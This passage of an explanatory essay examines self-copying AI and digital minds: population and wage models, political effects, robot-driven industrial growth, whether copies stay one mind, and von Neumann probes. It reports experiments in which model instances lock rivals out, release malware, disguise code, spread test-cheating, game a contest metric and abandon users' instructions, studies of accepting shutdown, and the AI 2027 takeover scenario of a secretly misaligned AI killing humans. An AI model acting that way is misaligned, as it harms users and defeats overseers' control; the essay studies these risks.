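| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
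| No | Yes | Machines replace people |
| Yes | No | The machines die out |
| No | No | Either may win, depending on the starting numbers and growth rates |

Neither growth rate appears in the two conditions. Fast copying can make machines the majority within years, but it affects who survives only in the last of the four cases. In the other three, the outcome depends on how much of people's room the machines use and how many machines the planet can hold.

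Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people or a trillion machines, and each person used room that would otherwise support ten machines. The populations would then settle at these numbers:

| Room one machine takes from people, compared with one person (α) | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 900 billion |
| 0.001 | 9.1 billion | 909 billion |
| 0.005 | 5.3 billion | 947 billion |
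| 0.009 | 1.1 billion | 989 billion |
| 0.01 or more | None | 1 trillion |

The machines outnumber people by at least 90 to one in every row, but the effect on people ranges from no loss to extinction. The α needed to eliminate people also falls as the machines find ways to power more of themselves. If they could power ten trillion, an α of 0.001 would be enough, so machines that each take very little can still displace people.

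The equations leave out much of what happens in real displacements. Grey squirrels compete with red squirrels for food and have been replacing them in Britain. Sheffield Pressbooks' *Interacting populations 1* notes that biologists increasingly think a virus, squirrelpox, also plays a significant part. The equations also assume that each population only harms the other. Machines that grew food for people would make α negative, so more machines would mean room for more people. Whether machines would harm or help people depends largely on who owns the machines and what they produce.

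### Wages at the price of a copy

Machines could take people's livelihoods by taking over their work, without robots or violence. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined that scientists would learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before they could design a mind from scratch. This "upload" would think and work like the person it came from, and people could copy it.

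One of Hanson's uploads is a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her job or possessions. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life it would consider worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own computer and body.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an uploaded copy of one needs $10,000 for computing power, upkeep and loan repayments. The first copy earns far more than it needs, so many more are made, all competing for the same work. Copying stops being worthwhile only when the wage has fallen close to $10,000. This would happen even if most uploads refused to take part, as long as those who accepted were too numerous to agree to keep wages up. Hanson concluded that there would be more contract lawyers than before, many of them copies of one person, and that many of the original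 lawyers would lose their work.

He expected this to take time, because workers have to learn each job. The early uploads would also lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. In creative work, a large family of copies might suffer from thinking too much alike.

Copying would also change what kinds of people existed. Uploads who disliked being copied would become a small share of the population, and eventually so would those who made more copies of themselves than their earnings could support. Hanson expected the most common uploads to be those who reinvested nearly everything and valued life even when it was hard. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of these brain emulations, or "ems", describes an economy that might double every month. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics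 with little personal life, so Hanson should not predict how ems would behave from how ordinary people do. This is a good objection to Hanson's descriptions of em society, but if Caplan is right, the fall in wages is more likely, since such workers would accept lower pay.

AI has advanced much faster than brain scanning since 1994, but Hanson's argument applies to any capable worker that is cheap to copy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes it for AI in general, using a standard formula for a country's output:

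Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour, and K now stands for capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add, which is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while everything else stays the same, wages fall by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to their original level. But land cannot grow with labour and capital, so Barnett makes a and b add up to less than 1. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers wages by about a fifth, and a thousandfold increase halves them.

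Better technology could outweigh such a slow decline for a long time. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson likewise expects computers to raise wages at first, by making people more productive, and to lower them later, by taking over most jobs. Barnett thinks that wages may rise for years after AI can do every job but that technology must eventually approach physical limits. He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

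In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors can ask for more. If copies of an AI can replace the workers, wages can fall to the cost of running a copy, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

Some economists reply that comparative advantage would keep people in work. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from hiring him, because typing would take her away from surgery. But this depends on her time being scarce. If she could run a copy of herself for a dollar an hour, she would pay the secretary no more than that. Barnett accepts that people could still find jobs, but points out that comparative advantage sets no minimum on what those jobs pay.

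Owning property is a better protection. Hanson expected total wealth to rise as wages fell, so people with shares in the companies that financed the copies could stop working and still get richer. Those who chose not to multiply would leave what he called "a rich but marginalized lineage". Caplan wrote on Econlib that a conversation with Hanson had led him to nearly the same view. In his version, humans would live well above subsistence, while a far larger number of intelligent machines would earn only enough to keep running.

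Land that grows food could also hold computers and the equipment to power them, and Barnett expects a large enough AI population to push up the price of land. Landowners would profit, but people who own no property and live on wages might be unable to afford food. Hanson recommended that governments tax uploads and their copies instead of banning them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. In a footnote, he admitted that such a tax would take from poor copies to pay relatively rich humans.

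### Votes and claims on the state

If the copies had the vote, they could use it to abolish that tax. A group of digital voters that doubled every six months would go from a fifth of the electorate to half in a year, and to two thirds six months later. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to control welfare payments and property laws. Owners would lose their main protection by legal means.

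Welfare would come under strain even sooner. If digital minds had an equal claim on a fund that pays every person $10,000 a year, the payment would fall to $5,000 once there were as many of them as people, and to about $1,100 three doublings later. The fund might grow too, but Shulman and Bostrom expect copying to continue until wages barely cover the cost of running a mind, which would leave little to tax. Dividing the money by need would be worse for people, because the amount that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

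Copies could displace a population this way even if each mattered no more than a person. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than any human could from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that one digital mind could outweigh one human with the claim that a great many could collectively outweigh humanity. Multiplication supports only the second claim, but enough copies could still win elections and exhaust a welfare budget.

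Both problems arise only if the law gives digital minds votes and benefits. Shulman and Bostrom do not think people can simply refuse to grant these, because some digital minds might have experiences and interests just like ours, and excluding them could resemble past oppression of human groups. They suggest asking what rules we would accept for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births with quotas or by requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make the duplicates share the original's vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

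These rules have the strong attraction of treating humans and machines alike, but they would be harder to enforce for software than for human births. A computer can copy a digital mind in secret, and a country that allowed unlimited copying would gain workers while its neighbours restricted it.

People could also lose political power even if machines never voted. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and that this has helped to make governments accountable. If machines did the work and the fighting, that need would disappear. Binder compares the result to an oil state whose rulers can ignore the public, and writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Qatar, which Mechanize cites as an encouraging example, also depends largely on oil and gas, and its citizens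 are rich because the state chooses to share the money with them.

### Robots that build robots

Software can bid for land and influence laws, but covering a field with solar panels takes machinery. To estimate how quickly machinery could multiply, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could expand. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace human workers and finds that physical output could double roughly every year.

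Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces. Building more factories is of little use without extra workers to run them. Once factories can also produce workers, most output can go into building more factories. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months even if people consumed half of its output. Doing without fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years.

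NASA's lunar seed factory had to fit all of industry into 100 tons. Binder's replicator is an entire national economy, which already makes most of its own parts, so the closure problem is much smaller. The calculation still assumes that AI can do all the physical work people now do.

The tables describe an economy that is already automated, and the transition to it would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two. A few tasks might also be hard to automate, but he thinks they would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it until output had grown twentyfold, which is a little over four doublings.

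He does not think regulation would stop the growth, because any country that allowed the robots would become far richer than those that banned them. A $30,000 robot working 24 hours a day at a job that pays $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They do not trust this trend, since it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and robot production would reach that level after five more doublings. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years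 or more elsewhere.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures are for factories run by people, and exclude the effect of robots building more robots.

Others expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without them, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They consider the case for doubling times as short as a week, and whether limited natural resources might prevent this.

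In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI manages the building of factories and robots. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, but it grows even faster by trading with the human economy and using up the human economy's old equipment. The two countries then replace their rival AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. They believe it will serve them both, but it secretly has goals of its own.

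People live comfortably on a generous basic income. By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only room left is where people live. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand there and spends about three months building around them. In mid-2030 it decides people are too much in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

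The forecast's robot output of twelve million a year by the end of 2028 is ambitious. It would exceed Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids two years later, although the fictional robots are of many kinds and superintelligent AI designs the factories. *AI 2027* supports the doubling time by pointing out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But this comparison leaves out the suppliers of the factory's steel, tyres and electronics, and cars cannot build another factory. Binder's estimate is better evidence for a similar figure because it includes the suppliers.

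In this ending, the robots' growth gives Consensus-1 a reason to want people's land and ends its need for people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a hostile AI could move against humans once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Čapek's robots attacked before they reached that point and died out, and Butler's machines could never have attacked. Whether an AI that competes with people and no longer needs them would kill them still depends on its goals, and *AI 2027* itself describes the scenario as one of many possible branches.

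### Sharing a planet

To survive alongside a larger machine population, people would need some land, energy and income that the machines could not take. A fixed reserve would be safer than a promise that each machine would use only a little, because total use would still rise with the number of machines.

Shulman and Bostrom think the share of resources reserved for humans could be surprisingly small. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and digital minds the rest. They argue that the third option could be almost as good for each side as getting everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If total resources doubled about 13 times, 0.01 per cent of them would equal everything people have now.

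About 175,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If people kept 0.01 per cent of it, they would have 17.5 terawatts, slightly less than humanity's present energy use. That could run their homes and industry, but if machines took the rest, there would be no sunlight left for farms, forests or the open air. An agreement on these terms would work much better if the machines expanded mostly in space.

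It would also have to last as the machines grew in number and power. Hanson thought a violent takeover unlikely if uploads lived and worked among people. He wrote that short people could in principle rise up and kill all the tall ones, but they have tall friends and would worry about which group might be next. Revolts and wars are more common between groups that live apart, so he advised against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property.

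The comparison is less reassuring if the machines are copies of a single mind, because they might have fewer reasons to fear one another. The comparison also assumes that people remain useful as workers, customers or friends. Short people would lose much if tall people disappeared, but by 2029 the machines in *AI 2027* get almost nothing from humans that they could not make themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that live good lives and want to protect the human share. These minds would have to build the same wish into the next generation. Shulman and Bostrom are unsure whether it is right to design a mind to consent to such an arrangement, though they note that its programmers have to give it some preferences anyway. People would be safe only as long as enough of the copies in each generation kept the original preferences.

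## Whether the copies remain one mind

A copy of an AI matches its original only at the moment of copying. After that, the two run on different computers and receive different information, so they may not remain the single AI that the scenario describes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, imagines an AI agent that starts seventeen instances (running copies) of itself to improve a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. The most important questions for the scenario are whether the copies keep wanting the same things and whether they can act together. Neither guarantees the other, since minds that agree about everything may still interfere with each other.

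Some copies would be rivals from the start, without any change in their values. Suppose Omohundro's chess-playing robot wants the world to contain as much chess as possible. Its copy wants that too, so they can share a computer without conflict. But if the robot wants to play as much chess as possible itself, the two have to compete for the computer, because the copy has the same goal but "itself" now refers to the copy.

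### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related minds whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The minds in his paper are brain emulations, like Hanson's uploads, but in a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

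Shulman's argument starts with office work. People are at their best for only part of the day, but an employer could save an emulation's state at its peak, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. Similarly, a trainer could put a million copies through different lessons, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Both methods need emulations that do not object to being deleted.

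Saved states would also protect a group's values. Its leaders could test copies in staged situations and inspect their software until sure the copies were loyal, and every later copy from the same file would start out just as loyal. Experience might change a copy, so each would agree to let a fresh one replace it before that happened. Shulman imagined billions of such copies staffing an army, a police force and a civil service.

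He gave several reasons why a mind might accept deletion. According to the philosopher Derek Parfit, what matters in survival is that somebody continues a person's memories and character. On that view, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting a party. Other minds might die for a cause, as soldiers do, knowing that their copies would carry on. Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would want them to care about one another, because a quarrel would harm someone it cared about.

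Competition would then favour superorganisms. If copying drives wages down to the cost of running a mind, even a slightly more productive group can outbid everyone else for computers. Superorganisms would also be harder to deter in war. An ordinary power would consider losing 90 per cent of its people a disaster even if it wiped out its enemy, but a superorganism could replace the same loss in fewer than four doublings.

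Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that strong loyalty is common in small groups but rare in large ones, among animals and in human organisations. He thought the drawbacks of keeping a huge population's values in line might outweigh the benefits. Shared values don't guarantee good coordination, and strangers can coordinate well through contracts and trade. An emulation would need no devotion to a group to agree, before it was copied, that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its computer.

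Hanson also pointed out that copies in different jobs learn different things, and that nobody may be able to merge what they have learned into one mind. A copy that is fairly good at every job would lose to the specialists. This is a serious problem for a replicator settling a planet, because mining, chip-making and navigation take different skills. Frequent deletion makes the problem worse, since a copy that returns to its saved state forgets what it has learned about the planet. Written notes, like those the copies left for one another in Zhou and Freeman's tests, could solve part of the problem.

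### How copies would grow apart

AI agents that start out alike can develop different personalities. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, put ten agents with no preset character into a simulated space where they could exchange messages. As the agents formed groups, their emotions and personalities diverged. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the memories of two agents and restarted the simulation. Each agent's later behaviour reflected both the memories it had received and its original character description. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and notes that they do not explain the mechanism. Agents with different personalities may still share a goal, as colleagues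 with very different temperaments often do.

Distance would make differences between copies harder to correct. Copies on Earth can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, but a copy at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would wait almost nine years for a reply from Earth. A colony there that doubled every year would grow more than four hundredfold in that time. For minds that ran a thousand times as fast as human ones, the wait would feel like nearly nine thousand years. Hein and Baxter conclude in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) that interstellar probes would have to make many decisions without consulting Earth. New software could still be sent from Earth, and they suggest that an AI could itself travel between probes as a radio signal. But they also say it would "gradually adapt" to the systems it visited (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *Future AI*, 2019),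 so it might introduce differences as well as correct them.

Copying errors are easier to control. If one new copy in a million came out with altered values, a population that grew from one to a billion would include about 16,000 altered copies, counting their descendants. Software can avoid nearly all such errors by comparing each new file with the original and discarding any that differ. This check would not catch later changes, such as those in Guan and colleagues' worm, which sometimes rewrote its own code. It also would not help if a computer were so small that it could hold only a simplified version of the mind.

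If some changed copies reproduce more than the rest, selection will make them common. Suppose a planet is already full, so each copy leaves one successor on average, but one changed copy and its descendants leave 10 per cent more. Unless chance eliminates the changed line early on, it will grow from one in a billion to half the population in about 217 generations. At three days per generation, that would take less than two years.

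This complicates Shulman's account of superorganisms, which he expected to limit their own numbers so that their labour stayed valuable. Any copy that ignored the limit would leave more descendants than the rest, much as a cancer cell does in a body. The others would have to find and delete such copies faster than they multiplied. Shulman's saved states would help, because changes in a copy's mind cannot accumulate if its successors all start from the old file. The group would still be vulnerable to whoever controls the file and decides which copies to start.

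### Tests with copies of one model

Researchers have begun to test how instances of the same AI model treat one another. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) examined whether instances are willing to be shut down, as Shulman's argument requires. Each instance in their simulation had to earn credits to pay its running costs, and shut down if it ran out. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown if this earned 10,000 extra credits for another instance that the researchers called its "continuation". It almost never accepted when they called the other instance a "fork" and left the rest of the description unchanged.

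Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 would usually accept shutdown to keep another model running, whether or not the other was a copy. This suggests general generosity more than loyalty to its own kind. Perrault and Wilder warn that framing easily changes how today's models behave, and that results from one simulation may not hold elsewhere. The findings show that a model can act as though it would give up its place for a copy, but one word was enough to remove this willingness in GPT Sol.

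Conflicting instructions can turn copies against one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three instances of one Claude model at a time. Each had to convert the same program on a shared computer into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rivals' programs, disguised their own code as a rival's and released self-replicating malware.

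The researchers ran this four-hour test 120 times with each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although some instances had first locked the others out. In many of the truces, the instances apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

The experiment is good evidence that identical weights do not make instances allies. It is much weaker evidence about copies that share a goal, because the researchers created the conflict by giving each instance a different task. Copies that share a goal could still come into conflict over subtasks, for instance if one had orders to build a mine and another to build solar panels on the same land.

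Anthropic also gave 45 instances the shared goal of finding security flaws in 15 pieces of software, and let them talk on a forum. A group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and its members built tools and began to specialise. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini reports that 16 instances wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. So copies that share a goal can accomplish a great deal together. Anthropic found the work harder to coordinate when many instances had to change the same files. Older models left much of their work unmerged, and some newer ones avoided clashes mainly by staying out of one another's files.

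Copies that share a goal do not necessarily share knowledge. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four instances with the same weights and the same aim had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single instance that had all the facts was almost always right, so the groups fell well short of acting as one mind.

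Copies can also change together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. An agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In the first fourteen of the seventeen experiments, all the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

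Cheating could spread without approval. Vaid planted one cheater in each of twelve networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12 per cent.

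These agents shared a task, so the study is more relevant to a united population than the fight over programming languages. It shows that copies can drift from their instructions just by seeing what other copies do, without copying errors or natural selection. This contact also makes them more alike, so a population in close touch might change its behaviour and remain united. But the agents picked up a way to pass a test, and Vaid did not examine whether they would adopt a new ultimate goal.

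The habit was also easy to lose. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, not much more than the 32 per cent among agents that had started without seeing a cheat. That result favours Shulman's proposal to keep restarting from a saved state. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it, and every copy of a model like this starts out with whatever protects it.

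Goals can spread in a similar way. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used a simple form of artificial evolution to find messages that would lead AI agents to adopt a belief and pass it on. They planted one converted agent in a team of six assigned to write software. In one run, the others took up the cause of whale welfare and started a project to preserve whale song. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among instances of some models but not others, and a short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete immunity. Without such a warning, an idea could redirect existing copies before any new ones were made.

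### Stories of divided minds

Stories in which a machine mind comes into conflict with its own double go back at least to the 1960s. In Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry" (1966), people are extinct and a computer named Solcom is in charge of rebuilding the Earth. After an accident damages Solcom, its underground backup, Divcom, takes over. Solcom repairs itself, but Divcom will not step down. The two work against each other and disagree about which of them their makers' orders now put in charge.

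In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL predicts that a part will fail, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is wrong. HAL blames human error. Clarke's sequel *2010* attributes HAL's breakdown to conflicting orders to report accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. This partly resembles Anthropic's experiment, in which the trouble came from the instructions rather than from a fault in the copying.

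In Stephen Baxter's "Star Call" (2013), a twin also stays on Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) quotes the opening, in which the mind of a probe bound for Alpha Centauri introduces herself as Sannah III, the third of four copies. She got the job because she was the keenest to volunteer, so the copies differ even before the launch. One of her sisters is kept as a "mirror" for engineers to study if anything goes wrong. The twin would be most useful early in the flight, before the two have had very different experiences.

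In Dennis E. Taylor's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)* (2016), a dead software engineer named Bob wakes up as the mind of a self-copying spacecraft. Each copy is slightly different from the start. The copies choose new names and pursue different interests, from exploring to rescuing the survivors on Earth. They stay in touch and mostly get along, because they have similar consciences and enjoy one another's company. In a later book, *Heaven's River* (2020), some of the distant descendants start a civil war with the others over contact with aliens.

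In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), a city of software minds copies itself a thousand times and sends the copies to different stars. Each copy contains a society, with its friendships and disagreements, so the expedition never depends on keeping one mind intact. The citizens want to explore and have no wish to fill the planets they reach with more of themselves.

Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* gives a more detailed account of how copies might stay one mind. An AI named Clippy takes over about a billion devices, many of which run small, specialised versions of it. The copies keep learning separately and send one another updates, which take several hours to combine into a batch from around the world. Later in the story, losing an instance matters as little to Clippy as losing skin cells does to a person. The method suits a single planet, but updates exchanged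 with a colony at Alpha Centauri would take more than four years to arrive.

In *The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions* (both 2003), a program called Agent Smith overwrites people and other programs in a simulated world until almost everyone there is Smith. Although the Smiths have overwritten very different minds, they never disagree about what they want. Their unity also makes them vulnerable. When Smith overwrites the hero, Neo, the machines that run the simulation use Neo's connection to them to destroy that copy, and all the others are destroyed with it.

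### What division would mean for people

Copies could displace people without staying united. Two hostile lineages would crowd people out as completely as one united population if together they took up as much of people's room. Unity matters more for a secret attack like the one in *AI 2027*. If one copy in a million were willing to warn people, a conspiracy of a billion copies would include a thousand informers.

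In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the managing director plans to build a factory in every country and make robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another and never unite. The rebellion begins before he can do this. The plan might have prevented a joint uprising, but it would also have left people everywhere living among robots prepared to fight one another.

Copies that remain one mind are likely to make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiments, instances of one model often made identical choices without agreeing on them. When they shared a system with limited capacity, they all sent requests at once. In one run they sent 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. But similarity also helped them to work together at other people's expense. Instances playing rival shopkeepers matched one another's prices to the penny even when they could not talk privately.

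*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to be wary of unity. In its model, AIs that serve people grow more slowly in normal times but do better during shocks. A lineage whose members act independently can prepare for both conditions, because some can serve people while others pursue their own ends. If all members have to act alike, the lineage cannot spread its risks this way, and full cooperation with people is the best strategy for growth under a narrower range of conditions.

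Divided copies could also bargain with each other, though they might leave people out. In several of Anthropic's runs, the Mythos 5 instances settled their dispute with a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. One instance privately looked for a measure that would seem fair to the others but favour its own language. The losers gave way peacefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

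Shulman suggested that rival superorganisms might keep a larger agreement by sending out inspection teams with one copy from each side, so that every side had a witness it trusted. Afterwards, the copies would go back to their saved states and forget any military secrets they had seen. Such an agreement could protect people if they had a share in it, or it could make a tyranny permanent.

Other powers might also combine against a replicator. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, "hegemonising swarms" turn everything they reach into more of themselves. The established civilisations disagree about much else, but they all have reason to suppress an outbreak, which they treat as a kind of pest control. They succeed because they are much more powerful than a new swarm.

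If no agreement held and nobody was strong enough to impose one, the lineages that spread fastest would gradually replace the others, whatever the first AI had wanted. Shulman thought minds hoping to prevent this would have to unite before they dispersed into space, while they could still enforce a common rule. David Brin's story "Lungfish" (1986) is set long after the chance to unite has passed. Human explorers in the asteroid belt find the wreckage of a war between rival lineages of self-copying probes, which different civilisations had sent out for different purposes.

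## Spread from planet to planet, and why none has been seen

A spacecraft can reach Mars in about seven months. Reaching Alpha Centauri would take more than forty years at a tenth of the speed of light, and no spacecraft has flown at a hundredth of that speed. Travel would add only months or years to each doubling within the Solar System, but travel between stars would take long enough to change how a population can grow.

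A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another planetary system, builds copies of itself there and sends them on. The machine mind in the scenario would have to travel in something like this to spread beyond the solar system.

### From Bernal's globes to a factory on a moon

The physicist J. D. Bernal suggested self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929, twenty years before von Neumann's lectures. His were hollow globes, miles across, whose human inhabitants would build more globes. *More Recent Developments* recounts that in 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib proposed machines instead, as a way to send a message in every direction. A radio signal weakens as it spreads, but machines that copied themselves each time they had travelled a fixed distance could stay equally close together however far they went. An expanding shell has four times the area at twice the distance, so the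 number of machines would need to double only twice each time their distance from the starting point doubled.

Other writers made informal suggestions in 1978 and 1979, and Robert Freitas then carried out the first engineering analysis, according to Freitas and Merkle. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, adapted Project Daedalus, a British design for a robot ship that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light years away. (A light year is the distance that light travels in a year.) His own ship would have to stop there and reproduce:

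1. Arrival: fusion engines take four years to bring the ship to 12 per cent of the speed of light. It coasts for 43 years, turns round and brakes for another four. It then goes into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet, and a 443-ton seed factory lands on the moon.
2. Mining: robots dig ore from the moon, while balloons floating in the giant planet's atmosphere collect helium-3 and deuterium for fuel.
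3. Building: over 500 years the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tons. The factory spends another 500 years making one new ship, with a new seed aboard.
4. Launch: the new ship leaves for another star, and the factory can start on the next.

Each ship would weigh 10.7 million tons, 94 per cent of it fuel. To build one, the robots would process about 60 billion tons of ore and leave a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius.

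Growth is geometric only during the first 500 years of the cycle. In that period the machinery on the moon doubles about every 52 years, because it makes only more machinery. Freitas calculated that if the seed started building the new ship at once, the work would take 390,000 years. If the factory grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, it could build three ships every two years.

Freitas meant the design to show that such a probe was plausible, but wrote that its "ultimate feasibility remains unknown". He assumed tenfold improvements in several technologies, and nobody has built the fusion engine that the ship needs. Some of his estimates now look too cautious. He allowed 54 tons for storing the six copies of its own plans that each seed would carry, but a memory card weighing less than a gram can now hold one copy. Closure is a more serious obstacle. The factory would have to make everything,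 including chips, from local materials, because the nearest spare parts would be six light years away.

The physicist Frank Tipler publicised the idea so successfully in 1980 and 1981 that people often credit him with it. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his argument about cost. A civilisation using ordinary probes would have to pay for one at every star. If the probes copied themselves, it would have to pay only for enough of them to make sure that one succeeded, and the others would follow "with no further expense to the original species". Tipler also thought the probes need never become obsolete, because their owners could radio them instructions for building newer equipment.

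However, an AI that wanted to explore only nearby stars would have little reason to copy itself. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, found that ordinary probes, each sent to a single star, return information sooner than self-copying ones if there are fewer than about a thousand targets, all within 100 light years or so. Self-copying probes outperform every kind of ordinary probe only when there are more than a million targets.

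Artificial minds would have an advantage over people in settling other systems. Human settlers would probably follow well behind their probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that a civilisation of software could instead explore and settle in a single step, because the minds aboard the probes would already be the colonists.

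### Why doubling cannot last in space

Copies on a planet eventually run out of room. Space has far more room, but copies need time to reach it. If ships travel at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, then after t years they can have reached any star within v × t light years. With ρ stars per cubic light year, the number of stars within reach is

S(t) = (4/3) × π × ρ × (v × t)³

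Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light years of Earth, or 0.0036 per cubic light year. The figures Valdes and Freitas use imply 0.0043. The table uses a density of 0.004, ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and a probe population that doubles every century.

| Years since launch | Probes, if they keep doubling | Stars within reach |
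|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 17 |
| 500 | 32 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 16,800 |
| 1,500 | 32,768 | 56,500 |
| 1,600 | 65,536 | 68,600 |
| 1,700 | 131,072 | 82,300 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 million | 134,000 |
| 3,000 | 1.07 billion | 452,000 |

Soon after year 1,600, the probes would need more stars than any ship could have reached, even assuming that ships never stop to build.

It also allows only one probe per star. If each system had room for a billion, the probes would reach the limit after about 5,100 years instead. Copying twice as fast would shorten that to about 2,400 years. After that, faster copying would make almost no difference, but ships twice as fast could reach eight times as many stars in the same time.

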